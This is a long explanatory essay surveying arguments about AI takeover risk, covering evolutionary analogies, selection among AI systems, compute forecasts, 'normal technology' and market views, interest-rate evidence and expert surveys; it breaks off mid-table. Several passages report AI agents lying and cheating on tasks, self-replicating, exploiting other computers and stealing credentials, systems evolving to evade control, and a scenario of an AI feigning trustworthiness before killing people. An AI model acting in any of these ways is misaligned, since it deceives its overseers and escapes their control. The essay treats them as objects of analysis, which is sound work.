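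AI developers use gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly makes small adjustments to the billions of numbers inside a model so that it scores better on its training tasks. The developers do not write the model's goals directly. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a model will come to pursue things that merely accompanied good scores during training. Once it has options it lacked in training, it may pursue those things in ways its makers never imagined. A superintelligent system would understand what its makers had wanted but would not necessarily share that goal.

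This supports a high estimate for Ngo's third claim, but one case is little evidence of how high it should be. Laplace's rule, applied to one past failure, gives a two in three chance that the next case also fails. The researcher Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that humans are a success by the standard of natural selection, since there are now eight billion of them. If he is right, the same rule gives a one in three chance of failure. Soares had argued a year earlier that people are not trying to maximize their genetic fitness, however numerous they become. His point about motives bears more directly than Cannell's population count on what a powerful AI would do with new options.

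Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, objected in 2023 that the comparison matches training with the wrong biological process. Natural selection works on genes, which set up a brain's learning rules and its circuits for pleasure and pain. People then acquire values by learning during their lives. Pope thinks that training an AI resembles this learning, and that natural selection is more like the developers' choice of architecture and training method. Developers can also adjust a model directly in response to what it does, whereas natural selection had almost no way to correct what a particular person learned.

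He reinterprets the taste for ice cream, a favorite example in this debate, in the same way. Our distant ancestors had no ice cream, and modern people like it because they ate it and found it rewarding. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding a system for behavior they don't want. In *AI Is Easy to Control*, also from 2023, Nora Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%, without giving a time frame.

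Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agrees that lifetime learning is the better comparison, yet he is far more worried than Pope. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he accepted that much of their reassurance may hold for language models, which learn largely by imitating human text. But he expects the most dangerous systems to learn more like brains do, from rewards and their own experience. Developers would then have to write a reward that reliably produces kindness, and he thinks nobody knows how.

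Pope's comparison has the advantage of drawing on billions of cases, while Yudkowsky and Soares's draws on one. Most children whose parents teach them to care about other people end up doing so, but a few become tyrants. Whether this is reassuring depends on how much power a rare failure would have and how closely human children resemble AI systems.

Both sides can also explain the AI agents that lie and cheat to complete tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this behavior because they think trained systems pick up aims their makers never chose. Pope would also expect it wherever training rewarded cheating. But if Pope is right, better-designed rewards should remove the cheating, even in situations that never came up in training. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the systems should behave well mainly where developers have tested them, and the problem should get worse as the systems become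 more capable.

### Competition between AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a different argument, about populations of AI systems, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). It could hold even if developers could give a system exactly the goals they chose, because developers whose systems put winning first might outcompete the others.

As Boudry and Friederich explain, Hendrycks uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must inherit what made their parents successful. AI systems can meet all three, because there are many of them, some succeed better than others, and developers copy features from the successful ones. Hendrycks adds that natural selection typically produces selfish creatures. Altruism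 evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or where others will return the favor, and he thinks AIs superior to humans will have neither of these reasons to be kind to people. AI systems could evolve selfishness quickly, because their generations are far shorter than even those of viruses.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the minimum conditions for evolution, but they think we can infer little about the result from this. Engineers borrow improvements from rival systems and make large redesigns, while organisms mostly inherit small changes from their parents. Most importantly, engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change and choose among the results. The two philosophers compare this with domestication. As Human Progress points out, dog breeders put down aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing, and this intense selection made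 dogs tamer. On this account, an animal is domestic or feral depending on whether people control its reproduction.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up this distinction in *PNAS* in April 2026. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry explains that they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. He agrees that ecosystem scenarios would be dangerous but thinks they are further away than the three suggest.

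Müller and his coauthors doubt that breeding is safe either. According to the HUN-REN Centre, where Szathmáry works, they point out that animal breeders selected for traits that didn't affect their ability to control the animals, while AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them and escape. Imperfect control adds to the risk because it selects most strongly for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people can judge complex systems only by their behavior, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders spent thousands of years judging dogs only by appearance and behavior. But a breeder who misjudged one puppy in a thousand risked a bite, and the same error rate could be unacceptable for AI systems that control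 something important.

So far, the evidence that AI systems might escape control is more about copying than evolution. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and another in which models made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behavior. One reader of Boudry's essay argued that the AI agents involved in the Hugging Face hack were already engaging in "functional self-preservation and replication" when they stole credentials and set up many short-lived copies of their working environment. But copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, which also require heritable differences between the copies that affect which ones last and spread.

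*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that met all three conditions. The researchers created populations of twenty agents, all running the same language model and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered a hard arithmetic question and earned 100 units of play money. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were altered copies of successful agents' prompts. The agents never learned the payment rule or received feedback, so they could not plan around the rule.

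| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement, no payments | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less stayed solvent, and writing less meant working out less of the problem. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder. Rewriting prompts is unlikely to have caused the collapse, because accuracy rose in the random condition, though not by a statistically significant amount.

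This result supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can change traits nobody meant to select for. It also counts against a simple version of the domestication reply, because people wrote the market's rules and still got a result they would not want. But the undesirable trait was bad arithmetic, which a paying customer would soon notice and which a different rule fixes, as the first market shows. The experiment doesn't test whether competition produces self-interest or traits that customers cannot see.

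These evolutionary analogies are hard to turn into a probability of catastrophe. In a *PNAS* letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) called the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply in governance without measurable thresholds. Mathematical models have a similar problem. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people control which systems get computing resources, at least at first, while the systems determine what their descendants are like. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) acknowledges that its parameters are hard to estimate and that, in reality, the organizations developing and deploying AI may mediate selection.

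Müller and colleagues use a decision rule that does not need the missing probability. Because expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, they say, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcomes within its range. Boudry objects that such caution also does harm, and says that opposition to genetically modified Golden Rice left tens of thousands of children stunted or blind. This part of their dispute is about values and would remain even if they agreed on a probability.

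### Evolution as a measure of computing power

In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She used several reference points from biology, known as biological anchors. One was the total computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should need no more computation than that, and probably much less.

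The estimate assumes that, at any moment, the nervous systems of all living animals together performed something like 10²⁵ operations a second, most of them in tiny creatures such as worms. Over about a billion years of evolution, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to a little over 10⁴¹ operations. For the low-end anchor, Cotra estimated that a single human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations from birth to adulthood. The two anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, so the choice between them matters a great deal.

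She gave evolution's total a weight of only 10% and put most of the weight on intermediate estimates, which combined the brain's size with what researchers knew about training neural networks. After adding forecasts of computer prices, spending and improvements in algorithms, she arrived at a median date of around 2050. Evolution's total mattered mainly at the late end of the range, as a rough upper limit on the computation required.

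Even as an upper limit, the total is open to challenge. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that intelligent observers would always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck, in which case repeating the same amount of computation would usually fail. The total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the bodies and environments in which animals competed. Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in 2021, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that biological quantities are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. As a warning, he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

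In August 2022, two years after making her forecast, Cotra moved her median to around 2040. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years, which soon looked much too cautious. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that for language models this computation had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, that rate would cut the requirement about 33,000-fold, compared with 16-fold if it halved every two and a half years.

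The low anchor also failed to predict the date. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty times the computation Cotra assigned to a human lifetime, but the economic transformation she was forecasting did not follow. Training runs still use far less computation than evolution did. The forecast has changed almost entirely because of what researchers learned about algorithms and spending, rather than biology. Agreeing on how much computation evolution used would barely narrow the gap between the LEAP panel's timeline and Christiano's much shorter one.

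This use of evolution also doesn't imply anything about danger. A person could accept Cotra's dates and still put the risk of extinction at 0.1%.

### Designed, not evolved

Some people also use biology to argue for low risk estimates. People want status, territory and power because their ancestors competed for them. Engineers make AI systems, so there is no reason to expect these systems to have the same drives, however intelligent they become. Boudry and Friederich attribute this view to LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who published it in 2019. Gowers's old argument that an AI would first need to have wants is similar, and speakers in recorded interviews make the same point.

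Pinker has defended the view for years. In a 2022 exchange that readers discuss in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In 2023, in remarks that appear in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he called discussions of extinction by AI "unmoored from evolutionary biology".

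By September 2026 Pinker's dispute with Alexander had turned personal, and Alexander challenged him to a public debate. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) declined the challenge but repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Pinker's long November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander coauthored in which a superintelligent AI waits until people trust it and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins reports that Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

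The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay in operation and acquire resources. Russell's version is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." An AI with a task and enough foresight to see what could stop it from finishing would have these reasons even if it had no desire for power. If this is right, the origin of human ambition is irrelevant, and the design argument rules out only one of several ways an AI could become dangerous.

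Boudry thinks the reply uses "goal" both for an evolved creature's lasting drives, which are tied to a sense of self and an urge to survive, and for an AI system's narrow, temporary targets, which depend on the task. In his view, a system without a task will "just sit there impassively". A gene's future numbers depend on whether it succeeds in deceiving a predator, but a deployed language model's propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone. *Instrumental succession* accepts the general logic of instrumental goals but finds no clear mechanism by which an AI would acquire them. It attributes apparent self-preservation in today's models to imitation of the human behavior in their training text.

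This weakens the claim that intelligence automatically brings a will to survive. It does less to show that AI is safe, since an AI that imitates a person trying to avoid death may take the same steps as one that wants to live. Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. His picture of AI systems doing brief, narrow tasks may also be going out of date. Another reader of his essay objected that AI agents now pursue goals for about an hour, and that this duration doubles about every seven months. If an agent works for weeks on a single project, whether it resists interruption may matter more than whether it has drives in Boudry's sense.

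Developers also have less control over these systems than the word "designed" suggests. They choose the data and the training method, but they cannot directly read what a model has learned. Boudry himself compares this with earlier breeding and engineering, in which people selected what worked without fully understanding it. The design argument is therefore stronger against the claim that AI will inherit human ambitions than against Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that training will produce ambitions nobody has seen before.

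Robbins, writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but disagree about "the nature of the machine". Boudry shows that a low risk estimate need not rest on that nature alone. He thinks current systems have no desires, yet supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents because a few million generations of competition could give them the drives their designers left out. If some escape anyway, he expects that people will need "docile and fully domesticated AIs" to hunt them down.

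## AI as a tool, a normal technology or a market

People who reject the species comparison usually see AI as a tool, as a technology that will spread through society the way electricity did, or as part of a market or something like one. These views tend to go with lower estimates of risk, though the market view can also support a high estimate.

### Tools and the people who use them

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this an increasingly common mistake. Margaryan, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that an agent acts with intention and forethought and can reflect on its own conduct, which current machines cannot do. On this account, people who describe AI as a competitor or a collaborator credit it with agency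 that belongs to those who design and control it.

If AI is a tool, a takeover is very improbable, because a tool has no goals that could conflict with anyone's. The danger then comes from people who build AI carelessly, use it to do harm or, as Margaryan warns, depend on it too much. Someone who holds this view could still think terrorists are likely to use AI to start a pandemic, so their p(doom) depends heavily on whether the definition includes misuse. The view implies nothing about timelines, because tools can improve quickly or slowly.

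The usual reply is that AI systems now work as agents over long tasks. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, estimates that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months (Zhao 2026, *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the AI Future*). Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, told central bankers that agentic AI differs in kind from earlier innovations. An employer and an employee may know different things, but they share concepts that let each explain a decision to the other. An AI agent may learn how people think while people remain unable to interpret or predict what it does.

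As with Boudry's point about drives, the risk depends more on what a system does over days of work than on whether it has intentions in Margaryan's sense. Margaryan also recommends that AI "should remain firmly under human control". Many people who fear a takeover would agree, but recommending this does not make developers more likely to do it.

### Why a powerful technology may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust published p(doom) figures, present their own picture of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class it with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. A reviewer for Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, praised the label but expected people to misinterpret it.

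The two computer scientists separate three stages that forecasts often treat as one, each with its own limit on speed. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation, or application, turns them into products, such as the AI code editor Narayanan uses as an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay. Diffusion is the spread of those products, first to early users and then to organizations that change how they work to benefit from them.

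Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is the electrification of factories, which took about forty years to bring large gains in productivity. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work and trained people to run it. Diffusion is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

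On this account, someone could correctly predict that a laboratory will soon have very capable AI but wrongly expect an upheaval soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to unfold over decades because "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). This fits McCrory's account of 2026, in which large companies have to reorganize their data and pay for expensive experiments before they see any benefit. He thinks today's models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in US labor productivity if their use spreads through the economy over ten years.

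Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on slow diffusion when judging risk. A company will normally test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so they doubt that an unreliable AI would acquire great power unnoticed. They expect people and organizations to keep control by monitoring systems, limiting their permissions and installing fail-safes. They also think much of the protection has to come from outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

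In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects six of the essay's theses, including that AI will diffuse slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment. Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make past technologies the right reference class.

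The argument that AI will spread slowly is weaker for takeover than for jobs or growth. A hospital may need twenty years to adopt AI, but an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends. If the danger begins there, slow adoption elsewhere provides little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to claim that AI research depends on slow feedback from the outside world, and much of their dispute with *AI 2027* is about this claim.

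### Models as markets and bureaucracies

The social and cognitive scientists Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans also rejected the picture of AI as an agent, but for a different reason. Writing in *Science* in 2025, they described large models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat condenses what thousands of farmers and bakers know about harvests and demand, and a buyer can act on it without knowing any of them. A government statistic condenses millions of lives into a category. A language model does something similar with what people have written and, like prices and statistics, leaves out a great deal.

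If AI models belong in the same class as markets, asking when they will become smarter than humans, what they want or when AGI will arrive is as misplaced as asking what the wheat market wants. The relevant questions are then who gains power from the new technology, whose knowledge it distorts and which institutions could correct it. After the spread of print, for example, societies developed editors, libel laws and peer review. The article gives reasons to expect serious conflict, but none for a high estimate of extinction risk.

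Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies is more apt for a model that summarizes text than for one that acts on its own for days. Markets and bureaucracies have also contributed to famines and wars without having any goals of their own, so the comparison is less reassuring than it first appears.

### Growth with many competitors

The economist Robin Hanson uses the history of growth as his reference class. In a 2000 paper, he fitted two million years of world production with three modes of growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. He thought this weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century, with an economy that doubles in days. He considers machine intelligence the most likely cause.

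Hanson makes this dramatic forecast but doubts that AI will suddenly take over. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that innovations come from many sources and that competitors copy or buy them, so no single project is likely to pull far ahead of the rest. AIs would compete and trade with each other and with people, under laws that most AIs would have reasons to obey. Someone who accepts this view can expect faster change than Christiano does and still give takeover a much lower probability.

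Economists' forecasts of economic growth with AI are almost all below 3% a year, while AI insiders forecast up to 30%, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Its author thinks both sides rely on starting beliefs that have little to do with AI. Three economists proposed consulting investors because they have money at stake.

### What interest rates imply

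In *AGI and the EMH* (2023; EMH stands for "efficient market hypothesis"), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates, the returns lenders receive after inflation, were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

A fuller version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), considers two possible outcomes of AI: the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, or everyone dies. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little or no reason to save now, so they lend less and interest rates rise. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would lower them while growth might raise them.

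A simple version of the rule assumes that doubling people's income halves the value they place on an extra dollar:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + growth rate + annual chance of extinction

With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. With growth of 30% it is 31%. But investors are uncertain, and uncertainty weakens the signal considerably. Suppose they think 30% growth might begin in ten years and otherwise expect 2% forever. The rule then gives these rates for a 30-year bond:

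| Chance investors give to 30% growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A bond that matures during the boom is worth almost nothing to its owner, who will be hundreds of times richer by then. A 50% chance of the boom therefore roughly halves the bond's value today. Spread over thirty years, that loss adds only 2.3 percentage points to the bond's annual yield.

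Extinction risk works in much the same way. If investors raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.1% to 25%, and spread the risk evenly over the years, long-term real interest rates would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. If they saw a 50% chance of extinction within three years, three-year rates would rise by more than 20 percentage points. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors don't share the most alarming short-range forecasts, but they can hardly settle the dispute between skeptics and people worried about AI risk.

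The rule has some empirical support. Chow and his coauthors found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and that the observations overlap. None of those countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, so applying the rule to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

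It also assumes that richer people value an extra dollar less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that this depends on the kind of growth. If growth meant only more of today's goods, people would have little reason to save for it. But it may also bring new goods, such as a treatment for aging, and people might save a lot to afford those.

Another assumption is that the people who buy bonds share in the gains. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that each household's share of future AI labor will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore race to invest beforehand, and interest rates rise substantially. But Blockworks describes a second paper by Maresca in which the safe rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. If the same economist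 can derive both results from reasonable models, a low rate is not clear evidence that investors expect slow growth.

Even a perfect measure of expected growth would not measure AI's abilities. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in capabilities has already begun, yet consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Such growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, enough buyers and investment, no ruinous cyberattacks, and AI that greatly speeds up research. They think 4% to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline, and 4.7% would double incomes in 15 years. An investor who agreed with them would see no reason to sell bonds on learning that AGI was two years away.

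### Where the argument stands in 2026

Real rates are no longer low. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He said this was still far below the rate that 30% growth would imply, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether markets expected 5% growth. By mid-August the rate had passed 3%, according to JRJ's *AI Infrastructure Bond "Black Hole" Pushes Up Real Yields* (2026).

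Some of this rise may reflect expectations about AI, a view that *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) attributes to JPMorgan Private Bank. According to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026), strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and some 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity. Expected growth from AI would then explain about a seventh of the rise.

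High real yields have many other possible causes. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links them to heavy borrowing by both AI companies and governments. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025. *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (Econbrowser, 2026) shows that real interest rates jumped after the announcement of US tariffs and after the start of the war with Iran. When AI stocks fell sharply in November, long yields hardly moved, which *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) took as evidence that government deficits were responsible for high yields.

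Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI by examining US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

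This is the opposite of what the 2023 argument predicts. Under the simplest model, the average release either lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points or lowered the annual chance they assigned to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Either would be a strange response to good news about AI progress. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that investors do expect more growth, so they regard US government debt as safer and accept a lower return on it. The type of release seems to matter too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

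In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes around AI releases in four estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. The natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but in the days around the releases the four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Investors also learn about AI on other days, but these results don't support the idea that AI explains the rise.

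Corporate spending suggests the opposite. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and planned roughly twice that for 2026, and argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. So market evidence does not support a single view of AI. The 2023 argument is still evidence against the claim that investors as a group expect explosive growth or extinction within a few years. But it has become a poor guide to less extreme expectations, because economists no longer agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates.

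### Competition that nobody controls

The many competitors Hanson describes make it harder for one AI to seize power, but also for anyone to slow down. In *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, a forum post about his own paper, Maresca quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who expects companies to build too many data centers and says "everybody's going to race". A company that thinks the race is unwise still loses customers if it drops out.

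Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed this worry in 2025 under the name gradual disempowerment, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes it. In this scenario, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, then let it make business decisions because it makes better ones than people do. Governments do the same. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that need disappears, the institutions drift away from human interests, and people eventually lack the power to pull them back, even though no AI rebels.

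AI could also weaken people's position in ordinary transactions. McCrory said that when AI agents bargained on people's behalf, stronger models systematically got better terms from weaker ones, and the people did not notice. Brunnermeier fears that trading by agents nobody can understand will make prices harder to interpret, which would damage the mechanism that makes markets useful. He recommends keeping separate markets in which humans can still trade if the others fail.

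Jedlička doubts that societies would let all this happen. He objects that the scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, and that they show people sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Workers can strike, voters can demand bans, and countries can take different paths. These possibilities are a good reason to reject a smooth decline as the default, but a weaker reason for a low risk estimate, since a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and Jedlička himself expects major social conflict.

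Nobody has to die in this scenario, so someone who pictures AI as a market could, without contradiction, give a very low probability of extinction and a high probability of permanent loss of control.

### The exchange between *AI 2027* and "normal technology"

Both *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared in April 2025. At a CSET workshop that July, members of the two camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to fail. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists eleven points on which Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the five together and wrote the first draft.

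Much of the agreement depends on how all five define "strong AGI". They mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within ten years. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor would regard their view as having failed.

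They expect AI to beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, perhaps by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that developers should face independent audits. They also agree that it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI very rapidly in secret. The table shows where they still disagree.

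| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and not from laboratory work alone |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as the lack of real-world data, still limit it |
| What do high test scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI can soon do AI research | Little about whether AI can do the job itself |
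| When will AI stop failing at simple everyday tasks? | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| Can people control AI without aligning it? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other controls will help to manage it |

The framing explanation predicts the near-term agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another. But the exchange also supports the causal explanation, because both sides can identify the step on which they disagree. That step is whether AI that does AI research would still have to wait for the outside world, and evidence could settle it.

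The best test would be how the pace of progress changes as AI takes over more of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor have said they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. One reader of the exchange asked about an intermediate case, in which AI does 60–70% of the research tasks but people still supply the creative ideas. *AI 2027* suggests that this would speed up research only moderately, because the remaining human work would hold it back. Both views predict much the same pace until the last part of the work is automated, so the test may not distinguish between them until then.

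In a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a participant recalls Narayanan saying he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. The deadline is an advantage of this test, but people could still argue over what counts as general or as working.

The two sides also jointly forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks wrong. The mathematical results that alarmed Christiano in November 2026 count against it, as does OpenAI's solution, cited by Moll and Imas, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Unless mathematics doesn't count as science, or AI doesn't count as working independently when people choose the problem, both sides were too cautious by more than two years. The *AI 2027* team had only barely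 accepted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so the early results should surprise them less than they surprise Narayanan and Kapoor. The results are therefore some evidence for the *AI 2027* view of capabilities, but they are no evidence about how quickly hospitals and factories will change.

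## What surveys of AI experts show

If people's pictures of AI drive their risk estimates, experts who see AI as a tool should worry less than experts who see it as an agent or a new species, even when they know just as much about it. In a small survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) concluded that some expert disagreement comes from such pictures. AI Impacts, a research group, has run a series of much larger surveys in which it randomly varied the wording of questions. Those questions have less to do with pictures of AI, but because the wording was randomly assigned, their results are better evidence of what causes answers to differ.

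### From interviews to a questionnaire

Field built the questionnaire from conversations that the researcher Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and added five on recommendation. Eighty-three agreed to share anonymized transcripts. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers the first eleven transcripts released, reports that Gates recruited participants by cold email, paid them, and interviewed them in loosely scripted video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked them about the alignment problem and the incentives behind instrumental convergence. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* adds that Gates contacted the participants again five or six months later.

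Field took 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to pull out the main objections and counterarguments, and reworked the top nine into statements that people could agree or disagree with. This based the questionnaire on what researchers say. But many of the statements are reasons interviewees gave, months before ChatGPT came out, for rejecting one argument, so someone who rejects that argument will tend to agree with several of them. None of the nine describes AI as a market or as a normal technology, so the survey could not have found a group of experts who see it that way.

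### Two clusters of beliefs

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the AI safety fellowship that funded the project. The fellowship participants make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, then rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

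| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
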